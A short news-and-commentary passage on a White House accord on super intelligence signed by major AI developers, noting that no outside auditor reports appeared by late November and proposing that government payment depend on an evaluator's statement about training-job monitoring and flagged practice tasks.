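On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". By late November, no signatory was known to have published an outside auditor's report under the accord.

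Two months is little time to hire an auditor and complete a serious examination, so the lack of reports doesn't show that the companies broke their promises. But without reports, an insurer or agency can't yet use the promises as evidence of closer supervision. A government could speed this up by paying the $31 million only after an evaluator it had chosen signed a statement listing which training jobs had monitors, which practice tasks reviewers had flagged, and what the developer did about those tasks.
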